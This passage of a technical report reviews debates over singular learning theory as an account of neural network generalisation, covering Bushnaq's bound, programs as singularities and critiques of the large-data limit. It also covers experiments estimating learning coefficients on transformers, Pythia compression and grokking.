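Vaintrob doubted that K(f) means much for how a network learns. Skalse replied that people's expectations about the world are largely expectations of computational simplicity, so an explanation of generalisation has to connect networks to computational simplicity at some point.

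Filan, the commenter who compared a three-neuron network with a four-neuron learner, sketched one way to make the connection. A single neuron with output a·tanh(bx) shows the effect. If the true function is zero, K(w) behaves like a²b² near the origin and λ = 1/2. If representing the true function requires the neuron, both parameters count and λ = 1. The Bayesian learner's leading error is then 1/(2n) on the simpler function and 1/n on the other. Because of how neurons work, the simpler function has the extra degeneracy here, whereas in the model a³ + bx the less simple function had it.

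Filan thought this was closer to a proof in SLT's terms than in Skalse's. Skalse expected that a proof was possible in either setting, assuming a small network generated the data. He added that it is not hard to justify the claim that networks favour functions that small networks can describe.

### Bushnaq's bound

Two years later, Bushnaq, then at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to join the two accounts. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning over all computer programs. Its total prediction error, beyond the unavoidable randomness in the data, is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data. Bushnaq derived a similar bound for a Bayesian learner with network parameters. For any parameter setting w* and any tolerance ε,

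total error over N examples ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total error of w*

The description length C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of the prior's volume occupied by parameters whose predictions match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. The proof uses only the parameters in this region, which lose at most ε bits more per example than w* does. It then adds C bits to the bound on the learner's total loss, because the learner doesn't know in advance where the region is.

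The derivation assumes exact Bayesian updating, yes-or-no labels and a uniform prior over a bounded box, although Bushnaq says it also works for other priors such as Gaussians. Unlike Watanabe's theorems, it needs neither unlimited data nor examples drawn independently from one distribution, so it also covers a learner that sees outdoor pictures of animals first and indoor ones later. But it requires agreement on all inputs, not just on average over the training distribution. For a regular model with d parameters, the best choice of ε gives a complexity term of about d log N, twice the (d/2) log N in SLT.

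The bound also gives only a limited guarantee outside the training distribution. It limits the total error over the whole sequence, for a learner that keeps updating on the correct labels. If C is 1,000 bits, the learner could still incur most of that error on indoor pictures after a million outdoor ones. A deployed network that no longer learns has no such guarantee that its errors will stop.

Bushnaq doesn't claim to answer question (ii). He defines a neural network as any family of functions with a parameter–function map, and notes that polynomials qualify. But he states the missing step precisely, in two conjectures. The first is that learning over programs does about as well as learning over network parameters, apart from a penalty for describing the network. He thinks something like this is true. The second is the converse, that whenever a short program predicts the data well, the network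 learner will too. This would require short programs to take up a large volume of parameter space, which the coding bound doesn't establish. Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false for arbitrary architectures and doubts it for polynomials.

He hoped to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can simulate a general-purpose computer. In the comments under *From SLT to AIT*, he explained the obstacle. If a short program leaves some neurons unused, a strongly negative bias keeps them switched off, and their other weights can then vary widely. But those weights can't take every value, so each unused part still reduces the volume somewhat. As a result, the proof multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than one. With a factor of two, for example, a 1,000-bit program could count as 2,000 bits for the learner.

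### Programs with a learning coefficient

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) approached the link by starting from programs and defining λ for them. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's instructions from a tape and carries them out. They let each reading go wrong with some probability, which turns the discrete set of programs into a smooth parameter space. An ordinary program is a point in this space with no reading errors. If it solves the task, it minimises the loss and has a local learning coefficient (LLC), the value of λ at that point.

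The LLC depends on how reading errors affect the output. Suppose a program uses an instruction once, misreads it with probability w, and gives a wrong answer whenever it does. The loss then rises as w², and the instruction contributes 1/2 to λ. If the program reads the instruction three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong only after at least two misreadings. This happens with probability of about 3w², so the loss rises as w⁴ and the contribution falls to 1/4. Murfet and Troiani show that, in general, error correction removes low-order terms from the loss and so gives upper bounds on λ.

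Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different LLCs, and with enough data the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. The LLC is lower for programs that tolerate errors better, which connects degeneracy to the internal structure of programs. But it doesn't measure program length, since every machine in the parameter space has the same fixed numbers of symbols and states, and so an instruction table of the same size. The theorems also don't answer question (ii), because they concern noisy Turing machines, and a trained network has a different parameter-function map.

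In September 2026, Troiani and Murfet proved a result that does involve program length, in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. For any Bayesian model that a computer can evaluate, subject to some smoothness conditions, they build one program that imitates it. The program picks a region of parameter space at random, narrows it as the sequence gets longer, and generates each new item from the centre of the current region. The probability it gives to any dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's own. Solomonoff's distribution includes this program, so for data that meet Watanabe's conditions, the code length it assigns is at most the value of the free energy formula plus a term that stays bounded as n grows and includes the length of the model's description. A low λ therefore guarantees a shorter description of the data, at least once n is large enough to outweigh that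 term. This resembles the conjecture that Bushnaq expected to hold. The theorem does not include the converse, that data with a short description give a low λ, and the converse fails for some models, such as a³ + bx, where the constant function 1 has the higher λ. The theorem covers suitable polynomial models as well as networks, so it does not change the status of question (ii) after the coding objection.

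## Whether the large-data theory describes trained networks

Skalse's second objection is that the free energy formula and the λ/n result become accurate only as the amount of data, n, grows. He called this large-data limit "fairly uninteresting" in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, because classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation there for every well-behaved learner.

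When a commenter asked which theorem he had in mind, Skalse cited one based on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Suppose the labels are yes or no, the class has VC dimension d, and the learner always picks the function with the lowest training error. If it sees on the order of

(d/ε²) · (1 + log(1/δ))

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is at most ε above the best in the class, whatever distribution the data come from.

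Another commenter replied that Skalse had acknowledged, in his own summary of classical theory, that such bounds are far looser than what networks achieve. As a rough illustration, a network that can fit every yes-or-no labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. To guarantee an error within five percentage points of the lowest the network can achieve, the bound requires at least 20 million images, ignoring constants. Skalse answered that he had meant only the case where there are enough data to outweigh the inductive bias, and that classical theory isn't adequate when data are scarcer.

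Skalse also expected theorems about the large-data limit to be weaker versions of classical ones. That seems wrong for λ/n, which describes the average case rather than the worst case, as Forré noted. The weakness of λ/n is that it doesn't show how large n has to be, and the objection is best read as a doubt about whether real datasets are large enough.

### Two valleys that cross

SLT is attractive partly because, if the posterior concentrates at the most singular points, researchers might understand what a network can learn by examining a limited number of them. Skalse's counterexample has two parameters and the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. The most singular point is the origin, where the axes cross, but a random walk on this loss spends most of its time elsewhere.

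Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover this loss, because the theorem requires an analytic function, which is smooth in a strong sense, and this loss has sharp creases. Skalse knew this, but pointed out that networks with ReLU units have creases too, and that smoothing the creases makes the loss flatter near the origin, creating a basin that is hard to leave.

The loss x²y² has the same minima as Skalse's loss and is analytic, so the two can be compared directly. The figures here are this report's own calculations, with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1 and, unless stated otherwise, n = 10⁶. With Skalse's loss, about 10% of the posterior lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates. This equals the share of the valleys that lies there, and more data do not raise it. With x²y², about 42% of the posterior lies in that region. The share reaches 50% at about 14 million examples and 90%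 only at about 10³⁹.

The concentration is so slow because the crossing differs only in its multiplicity m, which lowers its free energy by only log log n. If a third valley passes through the same point, as in x²y²(x − y)², λ drops from 1/2 to 1/3 there. The share of the posterior away from the crossing then shrinks like n^(−1/6), so cutting it to a tenth still takes a million times more data. The posterior concentrates much faster when the gap in λ is larger, and two solutions of a real network may differ by far more than 1/6. But Skalse was right that a singular point can fail to dominate at realistic n, even where the theorem applies.

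### Whether the neglected terms are small

Murfet accepted much of this. He wrote that he had often said SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning, and that the large-data limit was one of his main doubts. He thought only experiments could settle whether the approximation is valid. He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small sample sizes in a toy model, but that it was still unclear whether it gives insight into large language models.

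He also pointed out that the formula does not favour solutions that occupy large regions of parameter space, as is commonly thought, because a region's volume affects only the terms that stay bounded as n grows. Those terms can still be large. At n = 10⁶, a solution whose λ is lower by 50 has an advantage of about 690 units of free energy. But if just 1,000 of a network's millions of parameters each have half as much room around that solution as around its rival, it loses about 693 units, which cancels the advantage.

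In 2023, Vaintrob's intuition was that realistic datasets are large enough to reveal approximate singularities. But in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), he argued that SLT's predictions fail for realistic networks even when the learning is Bayesian. The theory keeps the number of parameters fixed while the number of data points, n, goes to infinity. To guarantee that its approximation holds in the worst case, n may have to grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He granted that worst cases often don't occur in practice.

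His other complaint was that the theorems require exact singularities, which a tiny change to the loss destroys. Take a single parameter w with the loss w⁴ + 0.001w². Strictly, λ is 1/2, because the squared term dominates near zero. With far fewer than a million examples, however, the posterior is so wide that the squared term has little effect on it, and it behaves as if λ were 1/4. The approximate singularity then describes the learner better than the exact theorem does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

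Vaintrob gave two cases where he thinks even the approximate version fails. One is a network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime p. A mean-field analysis, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one common distribution, predicts the free energy of a Bayesian network on this task, and experiments agree with it. To leading order, each neuron contributes a fixed number of degrees of freedom. No basin around a singularity accounts for this number, which comes from a numerical integral and is irrational, whereas λ must be rational.

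The other case is the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two thinner matrices. SLT gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the singular values shrink gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th value, with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap. According to Vaintrob, setting the small values to zero gives the wrong prediction for how free energy grows with n. He left out most of the mathematics for this case, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

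The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. One commenter was apparently Kaarel Hänni, judging by a reference to joint work with Vaintrob, and the other was apparently Murfet. Hänni found the large-data limit a bizarre setting for studying generalisation, which is "about guessing correctly after seeing only a small amount of data". Murfet objected to calling SLT a theory of the infinite limit. He said most of its mathematics deals with the difference between the loss on a finite dataset and the average loss over the whole distribution, and that physicists routinely and successfully use similar expansions.

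Hänni then defined the crux as whether the terms that SLT treats as leading are in fact larger than the ones it neglects when one compares the posterior probabilities of two functions. Hänni guessed that networks usually begin to generalise at a meaningfully smaller n than this requires, with weak confidence for Bayesian networks in general and strong confidence for very wide ones. Hänni asked Murfet to register the opposite guess if he held it, and disagreed that only experiments could decide the question, because one can also work out particular cases on paper.

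Hänni and Vaintrob have tried to do that. The slides for Hänni's talk, *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, present a result that Bayesian networks with any number of surplus parameters need little data to learn a target function that a small circuit can compute. This bears directly on question (ii), why neural networks in particular generalise well. In the 2026 exchange, Hänni said the argument doesn't use local geometry. At that point the result was unpublished, covered only certain priors, and might have needed an extra condition on the weights.

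### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Even a perfect account of networks that learn by Bayesian updating would leave open how SGD behaves. Based on the experiments behind his sampling claim, Skalse rejected the common criticism that real networks don't learn this way. SLT's own researchers took the criticism more seriously. Murfet thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian updating was probably bigger than Skalse believed, and Vaintrob thought many people underestimated it.

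By 2026 Murfet expected the gap between Bayesian theory and SGD to narrow. He predicted that the posterior probabilities of different regions would govern the statistics of SGD's paths to a significant degree, but said that the work to show this "remains in the future". If SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling, as Skalse himself holds, then Watanabe's results apply to trained networks wherever n is large enough, and his criticism rests only on the finite-data problem and the parameter–function map.

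### Estimating the local learning coefficient

To test any of this on real networks, researchers need the LLC at the trained parameters w*. They can't calculate it for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling. Starting from w*, an algorithm takes small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps it near w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average training loss of the samples − training loss at w*)

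where β controls how tightly the loss confines the samples. In simple cases this gives the right λ, such as 1/2 for a single parameter whose loss rises as w².

The sampling method estimates LLCs accurately for deep linear networks, where the true values are known. It is much less reliable for language models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues report in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that some conditions of the theorems behind the method don't hold for all neural networks. The estimates also change with β, and the one theoretically justified value was unusable in their experiments because the sampling became unstable. Their estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they consider unrealistic. They therefore compare LLCs only within one model, at different points in training and with the same settings.

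Simpler models show how estimates of λ go wrong. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted ordinary polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points. These are regular models, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada attributed this to the restricted range of inputs, on which different polynomials might coincide, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A more likely explanation is that 500 points constrain at most 500 of the 1,001 coefficients of the largest polynomial. Also, for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the twentieth power of x never exceeds one in a million, so its coefficient can vary a great deal with almost no effect on the loss. The estimator therefore measures how degenerate the model appears at a limited resolution, which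 can be far from the exact λ.

The same paper's estimates were closer to the theory for linear networks that multiply two matrices, with 100 inputs and r hidden units. The theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², apart from a constant. The curve has the right shape, but its values are roughly an eighth too low.

### Finding stages in training

Most experiments with the LLC test either whether it can detect structure forming during training or whether it can predict which function training will produce. Skalse expected SLT to be useful for studying phase shifts and training dynamics, but he had doubts about using it to predict the resulting function.

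The toy model that had encouraged Murfet comes from a 2023 paper by Chen, Lau, Mendel, Wei and Murfet. It is a tiny network that must represent several features in fewer hidden dimensions. With two hidden dimensions, the weights form the corners of polygons, and the researchers could study the loss and the LLC of each polygon mathematically. As n grew, the Bayesian posterior jumped from polygons with a higher loss and a lower LLC to ones with a lower loss and a higher LLC, as the free energy formula predicts. SGD moved through the same kinds of solution in the same direction during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that theory explains the Bayesian result, while the SGD result remains an observation. The theory did predict which solution a learner prefers, but the researchers knew the candidates in advance.

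No such list exists for a language model. In a study first released in 2024 and published in 2025, Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout training. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then tested separately what the model could do in each stage. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later formed the attention heads that let it continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Carroll, a co-author, emphasised that the method finds the stages without relying on details of the model or the data. This makes it useful for detecting when something changes, but the researchers needed other tests to find out what had changed, and they could not predict from the LLC that such heads would form.

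In 2025 Baker and colleagues at Timaeus studied how the data shape this structure by measuring how parts of a small transformer respond when the training distribution shifts slightly, for example towards code or legal text. The pattern of responses separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from those that handle common phrases. The method links structure to data more directly than the LLC curve does, but it starts from a model that has already learned the structure.

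Vaintrob admired this work but disputed what it confirms. It measures thermodynamic quantities, such as how an average loss responds to a change in temperature or data, and these are meaningful whether or not singularities determine them. On this view, an LLC curve can be very useful for studying a network even if Watanabe's large-data formula describes that network poorly. The success of the stage-finding experiments is therefore weak evidence against Skalse's objection.

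### Compression

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on LLC estimates. They proved that if two people share a model, one can send the other a dataset at an extra cost, compared with the best possible code, equal to the λ and m terms of the free energy formula plus a bounded term. A less formal argument then suggests that a network with d parameters can tolerate rounding its weights to about

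(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits each before its loss rises by ε. A network with a higher LLC should therefore be harder to compress.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. At each checkpoint they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of rounding levels at that point rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² of at least 0.98, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. Compressing the models by factorising their weight matrices gave a similar but looser trend, which flattened late in training for the largest model.

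The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LLC and the number of levels both rise during training. The paper's plots against training step look much like its plots against the LLC, so almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate well with the number of levels. The absolute values also don't match. For a model with billions of parameters and an LLC in the hundreds, the formula gives far less than one bit per weight, which no scheme that rounds each weight separately can achieve. The experiment supports using the LLC to track one model's complexity over time, but it doesn't test which function a model will learn.

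### Grokking

Skalse's one positive guess was that SLT might give a good account of double descent or grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalise. Grokking is suited to testing SLT's predictions because the two candidate solutions, one that memorises and one that generalises, are known.

Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs for training, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada hypothesised, by analogy with reaction rates in chemistry, that the waiting time before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorising and the generalising network. The fitted line sloped downward, with a low R². Lakkapragada counts this as support, although the paper's formula, as written, predicts an upward slope. A repeat with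 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions. Reaction rates in chemistry also depend on the barrier between two states, which the experiment did not measure. The analysis also left out the 332 networks that never grokked, so it doesn't show which networks will grok.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make a more careful attempt in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They point out that SLT describes what happens as the dataset size n grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset as SGD keeps running. They use the LLC only to rank the solutions, and attribute the timing of grokking to the dynamics of training.

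They also derive exact formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For addition modulo p, each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and quartering the outgoing ones changes nothing, which removes one degree of freedom. With K hidden units, and as long as K isn't too large, a typical solution has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

so each unit adds 79 when p = 53. Under further conditions, a solution that needs fewer distinct units has a correspondingly lower λ. This is the kind of ingredient specific to neural networks that Murfet said any answer to question (ii) must contain, and it ties λ to the number of units a function requires, as Filan's sketch did.

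In their experiments, the estimated LLC followed the onset of generalisation and varied with the severity of grokking across training settings. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC, which partly supports Skalse's guess. SLT gives a reason to prefer the generalising solution once both are available, but it doesn't predict when the switch will happen. The formulas also cover only one simple architecture on one task.

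The ranking also depends on comparing solutions within a single architecture. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes a regression problem with a sine-like target, in which a wide ReLU network memorised the data and a linear model built from sine waves generalised. The memorising network had the lower LLC because it had many more redundant parameters, so ranking the two models by LLC would have put the wrong one first.
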